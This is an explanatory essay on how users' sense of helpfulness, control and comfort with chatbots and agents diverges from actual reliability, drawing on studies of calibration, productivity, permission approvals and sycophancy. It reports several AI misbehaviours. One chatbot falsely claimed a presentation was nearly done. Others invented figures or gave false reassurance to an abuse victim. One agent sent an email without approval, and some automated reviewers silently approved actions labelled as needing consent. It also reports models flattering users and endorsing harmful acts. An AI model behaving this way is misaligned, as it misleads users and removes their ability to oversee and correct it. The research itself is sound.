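"Helpful" can mean at least three things. When a job applicant asks a chatbot for a cover letter, it may save her effort by cutting the work from an hour to ten minutes. It may write a better letter than she could have written. It may also make her feel capable enough to apply for a job she would otherwise have thought beyond her. A letter that overstates her experience could still save her effort and make her feel capable without being better than her own.

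Surveys often do not separate perceived helpfulness from actual accuracy. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published a little over two years after ChatGPT's release, found that 33% of American adults who had used a chatbot called it extremely or very helpful, compared with 61% of AI experts. The experts may have chosen more suitable tasks or written better requests, or they may have counted more things as help.

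AI can also save workers time without increasing their output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found effectively no correlation (0.008) between how much time workers said AI saved them and how much they said their output had changed, and 36.1% of users reported that their output had fallen. Both measures are workers' own estimates, so errors in either could hide a real link.

Users' impressions of quality and capability are not fully reliable. People tend to rate sycophantic answers as better, and AI advice can raise their confidence more than their accuracy.

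### From "it helps me" to "I can rely on it"

A chatbot's past helpfulness does not guarantee that its next answer is safe to use, though a user might reason that it does. The user may be wrong that the chatbot has often helped, it could have helped without usually being right, and even if it is usually right, its next answer could be wrong.

Perceived helpfulness is a poor sign of accuracy because users see the two at different times. They notice speed and fluency as soon as an answer appears, but they discover an error only if something later reveals it, and often nothing does. If ten answers in a hundred are wrong and the user finds out about three, the chatbot will seem to be right 97% of the time.

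This would matter less if people could spot wrong answers by reading them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they can. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the researchers used the probability of the chosen answer as a measure of the model's confidence. Chatbots do not normally display this number. The 301 participants, all in the United States, saw only the question and the model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. Each judged 40 answers, either to multiple-choice exam questions (answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2) or to trivia questions (answered by GPT-4o mini).

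The researchers measured discernment as how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities scored between 75% and 78%, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% or 60%. The probabilities therefore contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

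The researchers also measured how far people's confidence was from the truth:

calibration error = Σ (estimates in group / all estimates) × |average confidence in group − accuracy in group|

Each group contains estimates of similar confidence, such as those between 80% and 90%. For GPT-3.5, the error was about 29 percentage points, mostly because people were too confident. It was almost the same for people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic (28.9 points) and those who did not (29.2).

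In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The longer the explanation, the more confident people were that the answer was right. But they were no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% with long explanations and 57% with only the phrase.

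These models are now old, and the researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have been overconfident on these questions, so the 29 points probably overstate the error in ordinary use. The choice of questions explains less of the participants' difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones, because the models' own probabilities distinguished them much better on the same questions.

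Even a user who knew exactly how much a chatbot had helped in the past could infer little from that about the next answer. Someone who saves ten minutes on each of 49 questions gains just over eight hours, but loses more than that if the fiftieth answer contains a mistake that takes twelve hours to fix. The first 49 answers may give no warning of this, especially if the fiftieth question is of a different kind. Past benefit is a better guide when the new task resembles the old ones and a mistake would do about as much harm as before.

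### Misjudging the benefit

People can also be wrong about whether a system helped at all. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had one group predict how long 24 short tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and another group do them. The tasks included adding 27 and 56 and naming an Olympic medallist. People expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task, but the measured saving was 7.5 seconds and not statistically significant. On the easier versions, people with the chatbot took 70.2 seconds, compared with 60.2 for people without it. Writing the request took up much of the time with the chatbot, averaging 48.7 seconds across all tasks.

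The participants accurately predicted how long they would take unaided, so their mistake was in what they expected of the chatbot. People who used it did report less mental effort, but the difference was 0.62 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the predicted 0.90.

Those were predictions about trivial tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a better-known trial, in which participants judged the benefit after weeks of real work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects, meaning software whose code anyone can inspect.

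Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour. When developers could use AI, most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. At the end, the developers estimated how much AI had changed their working time.

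| | Change in completion time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% | |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | |
| Measured, February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured from August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured from August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

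A job that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but the developers' overall estimate implies 48 minutes. The 71-minute figure is based on the times they reported for each task, some of which the researchers compared with screen recordings, so the developers' own reports contradicted their overall impression.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they knew fairly well which tasks would be long. The effect of AI is probably harder to notice because nobody does the same task twice. A developer who finishes a task in 71 minutes with AI never learns that it would have taken an hour without it, and tasks differ so much in length that a 19% change is easy to miss.

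In the recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more on writing requests, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort. Becker and colleagues considered whether developers were trading speed for ease, but found the evidence unclear. If they were, AI did help them by making the work easier, although they had reported that it made them faster.

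The slowdown came from a particular setting, with only 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects had over a million lines of code and strict standards. AI has less to offer developers who already know the code that well.

Newer tools have probably reversed the result. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The last two rows of the table give its estimates, and both intervals include zero. METR (2026) argued in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the true speed-up was probably larger, because the people who gained most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably added to the problem.

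In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants used AI and had eight hours to speed up the same program for training an AI model. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using its older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot had no group working without AI, but both models are later than those in the original trial, and such a large difference between them makes the slowdown that trial found in early 2025 a poor guide to current tools.

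People may still misjudge their gains. *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, a survey by METR (2026), asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast, but that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question's wording. For example, someone might use AI to build a data display in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed it.

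METR suspects that even the estimates of value are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. The researchers could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Measuring the current gap between believed and actual gains would require collecting data on both from the same people using current tools.

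A worker may also judge correctly how much AI helps them but overlook the extra work it creates for somebody else. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) examined records of software work at 718 firms. AI made programmers more productive at writing code, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, which carry out longer tasks on their own, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. The person using the agent saw the time it saved them, but a colleague may have spent some of that time finding the mistakes.

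### Carrying on despite the errors

Many people know that chatbots make mistakes and use them anyway. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Between April and July 2025, the participants recorded video diaries and sat for interviews of about two hours in their homes and offices.

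Participants most often described a gain in agency, a sense of being more able to shape their own lives. This kind of helpfulness is a feeling of being capable, which is broader than feeling in control. For example, one man identified a part he needed to mend a door, and a parent in Singapore felt able to question the clinicians who supported their autistic son. People with unsettled lives and little support tended to report the largest gains, while some people with secure lives and firm confidence in their abilities reported none.

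These gains often mattered more to users than errors. Rhonda, a business owner in her thirties, asked a chatbot at short notice to make a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, but ten hours before the meeting it failed to deliver, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using chatbots because she felt they had raised her from 60% to over 80% of her potential and helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

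Sal, an American medical student, asked a generative AI tool for investment advice, and it gave him an invented figure. He realized the figure was invented only after a long exchange, but laughed it off. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he told the researchers.

In Beacock and colleagues' study, participants seemed to be judging themselves rather than the chatbot's reliability, by asking what they could do with a chatbot that they could not do without one. The researchers conclude that the usual accounts of trust in machines no longer explain what people do. According to those accounts, trust grows as a machine succeeds and shrinks as it fails, and people use machines they find reliable.

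This is a good objection to treating reliability as the only reason for use, but a weaker objection to Lee and See's definition of trust. Rhonda still expected chatbots to help her achieve her goals, which is trust in their sense. Sal said he did not expect the answers to be correct. If so, he relied on a system without trusting it, which Everett and colleagues found to be less well documented than the reverse. His behaviour is harder to interpret, since a person with no trust at all would probably have checked the figure sooner.

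The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose enthusiastic early users. This excluded anyone who had given up chatbots after a bad mistake, so the study cannot show how often errors drive people away. The researchers did not test whether the gains were real, and they acknowledge that some may be illusory and that interviews cannot establish causation. Several of them work for Google, which paid for the study and sells a chatbot. The finding that users forgive errors suits Google's commercial interests, although most participants mainly used ChatGPT, and the paper also reports their fears of becoming dependent or "getting dumb".

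### When a fallible tool is worth using

Rhonda and Sal were not necessarily being foolish. Teddy, a salesman in the same study, accepted a small chance of error when he thought the consequences would be minor. A tool that is sometimes wrong can be well worth using if its user catches the mistakes that matter. The average gain from each answer can be written as:

- without checking: s − eL
- with checking: s − k − e(1 − d)L

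Here s is the time an answer saves, e is the share of answers that are wrong, L is the time lost to an uncaught error, k is the time a check takes, and d is the share of errors a check finds. If we ignore the time needed to correct those errors, checking is worthwhile when edL > k.

Suppose each answer from a chatbot saves the user 20 minutes, but one in twenty is wrong, and each uncaught error wastes ten hours. Without checking, the user loses an average of 10 minutes per answer. With a five-minute check that catches 80% of errors, the user gains an average of 9 minutes. But a user who never traces the lost hours back to the chatbot will think every answer saves 20 minutes and see no reason to check.

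The argument also depends on the check being able to reveal errors. Rhonda asked the chatbot whether her presentation was on track, but its assurances were no more reliable than its work. She would have learned more by opening a draft. Teddy's rule requires a fair idea of how often the answers are wrong and how much harm a wrong one would do, and he was relying on his own impression of both.

Users can check some of a chatbot's answers just by using them. Tom, a computer science student whom Bouyzourn and Birch interviewed, trusted ChatGPT to find faults in his code because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". The program may still contain other faults, but Tom learns whether the one he asked about has gone. Dagmar, a German lawyer in the study by Beacock and colleagues, used chatbots for translation in her practice and said wrong results could be so believable that she found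 them hard to tell from right ones. To check a translated contract, she would have to compare it with the original clause by clause, which could take much of the time the chatbot had saved.

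## Feeling in control and being in control

Users who can correct a chatbot may worry less about its mistakes than users who can't. Felt control is the sense of being able to steer, correct or stop a system, but the term can refer to at least four different things.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to draft a letter to a landlord who has kept her deposit. She can choose whether to use the chatbot at all, steer its output by asking for a firmer tone, and override it by deleting a paragraph or never sending the letter. But if the draft gives the wrong legal deadline, she has to notice the error before she can correct it, which requires knowing the deadline or looking it up.

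Someone who uses a chatbot to write a letter makes choices, steers and edits every time, so she regularly sees that she can do these things. She gets no such evidence about whether she can notice errors, because an error she misses looks to her like a correct sentence. She may therefore feel fully in control of a letter that contains errors.

### The illusion of control

In a 1975 paper, the psychologist Ellen Langer named the illusion of control, an expectation of success that is higher than the real odds justify. She argued that people form it when a game of chance has some features of a game of skill, such as choice, practice or competition. In one of her experiments, office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar, each with the same chance of winning. Some picked their own ticket, and others took the one the seller gave them. Before the draw, those who had picked their ticket wanted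 $8.67 on average to sell it, while the others wanted $1.96.

Unlike lottery players, chatbot users have some influence over the outcome, so the illusion would lie in overestimating how much their influence improves the answer. Someone who has reworded a question five times has both practised and made choices, and may expect the fifth answer to be more accurate than the first, when it may only be closer to what they had in mind.

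### Slight control over a forecast

People often refuse to use an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether a little control would change their minds.

In the first of three studies, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a standardised mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. A statistical model had made estimates from the same facts, and the researchers told participants, truthfully, that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most participants had to decide at the start whether to use the model's estimates or only their own. The researchers randomly varied how much people who chose the model could change its estimates. In the second study, 816 people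 did the same task online, and some could make only very small changes.

| Permitted changes to the model's estimates | Chose the model, first study | Chose the model, second study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles each | | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles each | | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 71% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% | |

Being allowed to adjust a model's estimates by up to 2 percentiles could improve their accuracy only slightly. Moving every estimate by the full amount in the right direction would, at best, have cut the average error from 17.5 percentiles to 15.5. Yet about as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust its estimates by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 10. Those limited to 2 percentiles moved the estimates by only 1.33 on average. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control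 over the result but were fairly insensitive to how much they had.

In both studies, people who could change the model's estimates made smaller errors on average and earned more than people who could not. They did better because more of them used the model, not because of their corrections, and the model was much more accurate than unaided guesses.

The third study had 818 participants and two rounds of ten estimates. In the first round, the researchers assigned some people to use the model's estimates unchanged, some to adjust them by up to 10 percentiles and some to adjust them freely. People who had to use the estimates unchanged were the least satisfied, but they made significantly smaller errors than those who could adjust them freely. Everyone then learned how far off their first-round estimates had been and chose a method for the second round.

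Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% now chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to. Having had some control apparently made people more willing to give it up. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation, since people who had used the model unchanged had made no estimates of their own and so had not seen how hard the task was.

In the second round, the average error was 24.5 percentiles for people who relied on their own judgment, 20.25 for those who adjusted the model freely, 17.9 for those who adjusted it within limits and 18.2 for those who used it unchanged. The difference between the last two figures is not statistically significant. People chose their own method, so the more careful ones may have chosen the better methods. But the researchers randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or free adjustment, and those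 offered limited adjustment did better overall.

The effect also occurs with forecasts made by people. In a further experiment, letting participants make small adjustments raised the share willing to use another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share willing to use an algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

Greater willingness to use a model does not always improve the results. In an earlier draft, Dietvorst and colleagues described an experiment in which people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. When people could replace 10 of the model's 20 estimates, 77% chose to use it, compared with 47% of those who could change nothing. But the people who could replace estimates were no more accurate, partly because they made large changes.

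The benefit depended mainly on the model being more accurate than the people. If the model is off by 18.2 percentiles and people alone by 24.5, figures based on the second-round errors, then raising the share who use the model from 47% to 70% reduces the average error from about 21.5 to 20.1. If the model were instead worse than the people by the same margin, with an error of 30.8, the same rise in use would increase the average error from about 27.5 to 28.9. A slight feeling of control would also draw people towards a bad model, unless they knew it was bad. These participants knew the model's average error before they decided, but chatbot users seldom have such a figure for the question they are asking.

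### "I can correct it, so I am safe"

The tenant might reason that because she can correct anything in the letter, she need not worry about the chatbot's mistakes. How far this protects her depends on two separate quantities. The share of outputs that end in an uncorrected error is:

e(1 − dr)

Here e is the share of outputs that contain an error, d is the share of those errors that the user notices, and r is the share of noticed errors that she can still correct. Suppose one letter in ten contains a legal error and she notices a fifth of them. Even if she can correct every error she notices, 8 letters in 100 will still be wrong. Raising d would reduce that number, though the extra checking would take time. Better editing tools would not help her, because r is already 1.

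The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment could always keep their own answer, but they gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

In *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026), 21 of 24 adults who regularly turned to generative AI for emotional support described an awareness of their own agency and control over the conversations. They spoke of leading the exchange, taking answers "with a grain of salt" and judging for themselves whether a response was valid. All 24 kept diaries for two weeks and then gave interviews, and most also shared transcripts of their chats.

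Participants also based their trust partly on control. Seventeen described learning to shape the responses by rewriting their instructions, supplying background or telling the AI what they disliked. A participant whom Volpato and colleagues call Miran trusted the AI somewhat more after giving it specific instructions on how to reply. Another, Xiam, felt unseen when reading the responses, but felt "more seen" after changing the prompt. Both had real control over how the AI answered, but their changes did not test whether its advice was sound.

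The transcripts also suggest that the AI did some of the steering. Its messages averaged 266 words, while the users' averaged 38. In 42 of the 75 conversations, the AI asked a personal question within its first three messages, so it helped set the topic. When one participant said he feared that an abusive relative would find him, a chatbot replied that it had seen many people in that situation and that none had been found. He could have told it to stop or to be more cautious, but he could not have checked its claim from anything in the conversation.

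Many participants reasoned that because the user runs the conversation, the user is mainly responsible when it goes badly. Gab pointed out that nobody forces people to use the AI or follow its advice. This argument has some force when users follow advice they could have recognised as bad, but much less when they had no way of telling. Some participants worried about being misled without realising it. Users who blame every poor answer on a poorly worded question may also continue to overestimate the system's reliability.

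Volpato and colleagues warn against reading too much into the remarks about responsibility, because most participants took the interview question to be about an imaginary user and might have answered differently about harm to themselves. The study recruited people who already used AI for this purpose every week, and it shows that a sense of control is common among such users. It did not measure how often they caught bad advice, so it does not show how well founded that sense of control is.

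### Regret after delegating

The tenant can reread her letter before sending it, but an AI agent that sends emails or changes files itself may take that opportunity away. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. All had used chatbots, but few had much experience of agents. The tasks used invented files and a test email account. After each task, the students gave ratings from 1 to 5.

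| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first | Wanted to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Identify the final version of an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

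The agent sent the email without showing it to the students first. All 20 named this as the riskiest part of the task, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted without explicit permission, however well it did the task. Eight students had a milder version when the agent saved a schedule to their folder without telling them.

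High stakes alone do not explain why the students trusted the agent less with the email. Choosing the wrong version of an assignment could lower a student's grade, yet they trusted the agent with that task about as much as with the trivial ones. They could look at the file before handing it in, whereas the email had already gone to another person. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways, so the study cannot show which difference mattered. The email task also had the lowest rating for success, so some of the lost trust may reflect a worse result.

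The students felt that they had lost control, and they were right, because nobody can correct an email that has already been sent. In the formula, r had fallen to zero. They wanted the final say back, even when they had given the instruction themselves. One student had told the agent to send the email and still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions".

Users' wish to check results did not differ significantly between tasks, though checking an email is less useful after it has been sent. A request for approval before sending would have restored their ability to stop the email. Whether it would have prevented a bad one depends on how carefully they read it, and they might read the hundredth email less carefully than the first.

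### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

The largest body of data on this comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time of the company's first report, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions.

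Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how users oversee the agent. Beginners approve each step, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

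That is plausible, but the company lists other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more intervention regardless of who supervises them. The default settings also push beginners towards step-by-step approval, so some of the change may just be users adjusting the product to their preferences. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* drew a less flattering conclusion from the same figures: experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. The figures fit both descriptions, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but 91% of turns still ran without an interruption.

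Many interruptions are not attempts to catch mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Claude itself sorted by cause, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, and stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others interrupted because they had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

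Users can also object after the agent has finished, so counting interruptions misses some objections. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to public logging, most of them using Claude Code. These users interrupted in only 4.5% of turns but pushed back in 45.7%, often with a correction or a report that something had failed. Yet they kept 65.0% of the agent's lines when it wrote practically all of the code, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues say this could mean better output or less scrutiny. Code from the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly everything also introduced about 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line as code that people wrote themselves, so better output is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

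### What a 97% approval rate can show

A second report, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), states that users approve 97% of permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but a plan leaves room for disagreement about how to do a job, while most permission requests are for routine commands that deserve approval.

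The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are careful, because it measures how often they approve requests, not how well they spot dangerous ones. For example, two users might each see 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous. One reads them all and rejects the 10 dangerous ones, plus 20 harmless ones that she would rather handle differently. The other reads none and rejects 30 at random. Both approve 97%, but the careless user will probably let through nine or ten of the dangerous requests.

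Measuring discernment requires planting dangerous requests and seeing who stops them. Anthropic had an outside research firm do this with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know what the study was measuring. Partway through a coding session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. All the testers could reject it, but only 143, or 13.6%, did. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

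This is good evidence that people stop reading, at least under those conditions. It is weaker evidence about ordinary users because, unlike them, the testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test could do harm. Ordinary users could well catch more than 13.6%, though the decline during a session is what we would expect if routine requests wear down attention.

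The company used these findings to justify a change in its product. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team subscriptions have started in "auto mode", in which an automated check examines each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The testers caught only six of the commands it missed, which would have raised the combined figure to 89.6%. The software developer Simon Willison agreed that constant requests for approval do not make people behave safely, but pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

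Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic did not randomly assign people to the two modes, so differences in the users or their work may explain part of the gap.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the interpretation that users approve requests without paying attention. It sells the agent, built the automated check, and advertises auto mode as a way to get more work done with fewer interruptions. In February it had argued that rules requiring a person to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and such rules would also slow its product down. Its earlier report presents experienced users who approve less and interrupt more as active monitors,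 while the later one presents people who approve nearly everything as clicking by reflex. Both may be right, since a programmer can ignore routine requests and still watch the work as a whole, but both conclusions favour fewer requests for approval. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Users may also have less opportunity to approve actions than the settings suggest. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that a setting labelled "Needs approval" did not always mean that the user was asked. Sometimes an automated reviewer approved the action without telling the user. A person who chose that setting would reasonably believe that nothing could happen without their consent.

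*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that when people approve requests as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its configuration states. It recommends judging human approval by how long people spend on each request, how often they edit or reject one, and whether they catch deliberately incorrect proposals, which the software will not carry out even if approved. Most users know they can stop the agent, but they have never taken such a test and so don't know how often they would.

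## Comfort with a warm or agreeable assistant

People may also worry less about an assistant's mistakes because it is pleasant to talk to. This comfort has at least four parts, and a person can have one without the others.

Suppose a man missed his best friend's wedding for a work trip, and the friend no longer answers his messages. He asks a chatbot whether he was wrong. The conversation is easy because he can start anywhere and nobody interrupts. He may feel understood when the reply describes how torn he must have been. He may disclose something he has told nobody else, such as that the trip was optional. He may also be willing to let the assistant write and send a message to his friend. Willingness to delegate can lag behind the other forms of comfort, as it did among the students whose agent sent an email before they had seen it.

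### When ease is a sign of competence

Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that people may judge AI by the cues they use to judge one another. They cite a meta-analysis in which the best predictors of trust between people were the trusted person's reputation and how close the two people were. Users know little about a chatbot's reputation for answering questions like theirs, but a friendly conversation can make them feel close to it within minutes.

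Feeling at ease with a human adviser can be a fair sign that the adviser is competent. Patients tell a doctor more when she puts them at ease, which may improve her diagnosis. Similarly, when a chatbot asks a man whether he could have skipped a trip, the question makes him feel understood and draws out the fact that good advice depends on. Praise for his honesty would feel just as pleasant, but a chatbot can add praise to any answer, so the praise is not a sign of good advice.

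A cue helps a user to judge an answer only if it is more common with right answers than with wrong ones:

value of a cue = (share of right answers that have it) / (share of wrong answers that have it)

If the result is 1, the user learns nothing from the cue. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) designed an experiment where warmth had this value. They prepared a right and a wrong answer to each of six difficult factual questions, then had a chatbot rewrite both in a warm style, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" Each of 199 participants used either a warm or a neutral chatbot, saw three right and three wrong answers, and could search the web.

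Participants using the warm chatbot had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer (95% interval roughly 1.1 to 3.9 times). The odds of agreeing with a right answer rose by almost as much, though that result just missed statistical significance. Warmth seems to have made people readier to accept any answer, with little effect on their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It had no significant effect on how often they checked or how many questions they got right. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so the extra agreement helped about as often as it hurt.

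### Conversational style and wrong answers

*Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar) randomly assigned 477 people to either a more conversational or a less conversational version of a health assistant that gave only wrong answers. People trusted the more conversational version more, even when its claims were absurd. One such claim, according to Liao, was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (quoted in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

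Liao and Sundar attribute the effect to what they call the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgements and cannot detect emotion. A conversational reply makes people less likely to apply it. The heuristic is a poor guide to whether a medical claim is true, since looking up a fact takes no emotional insight, but people who don't apply it have one less reason to be careful.

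The researchers also varied whether people could check the answer. Some saw a small warning icon, some had an optional verification button, some had to click the button before going on, and the rest had neither. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those given the choice did so, and they may have been more doubtful to begin with. Because every answer was wrong, any loss of trust counted as an improvement, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have done equally well.

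Human-like cues differ in their effects. In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (2026), Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues showed 1,485 American adults the same 20 scripted answers about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Some participants also heard a synthetic voice read the answers aloud. The system called itself "I" for some participants and "the system" for others. Participants rated the answers as more accurate when they heard the voice.

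Generation Z, aged 18 to 26, trusted the system least and rated its answers least accurate, but the voice raised perceived accuracy by about the same amount in every generation. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), an abstract from the same project covering 1,530 people, reported no general effect of the system saying "I". Baby boomers were more likely to want to check answers about medication and illness, while Generation Z was more likely to want to check answers about cooking.

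Differences between countries may be larger. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) found in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* that human-like design led people to attribute more human qualities to AI, but its effects on engagement and trust varied around the world.

### Agreement

A chatbot can also make people comfortable by taking their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms a user's actions or self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with the user. If a user writes that he thinks he did something wrong, the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts him but affirms what he did.

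The researchers first tested 11 models, including older versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean percentage points, because one of the human rates was 0% and a ratio to zero is undefined. On 3,027 requests for advice, people affirmed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The human rate was 0% because the researchers chose only posts where the forum had voted against the writer. The models also endorsed 47% of 6,560 descriptions of harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

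These percentages leave out replies that took no clear side. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to advice requests took one. The models therefore gave no clear verdict in most cases, but when they did, they usually affirmed the user.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed one of their own real conflicts over eight turns with a model set either to affirm or to disapprove. The table gives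 the estimated effect of affirmation compared with disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined conflict, style varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
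| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an affirming one.

People's belief that they were right and their willingness to make amends depended on whether the reply took their side, and a warm style made no significant difference to either. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced these judgements just as much. Many participants described the affirming models as "objective" or "fair", and in the second experiment affirmation had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective.

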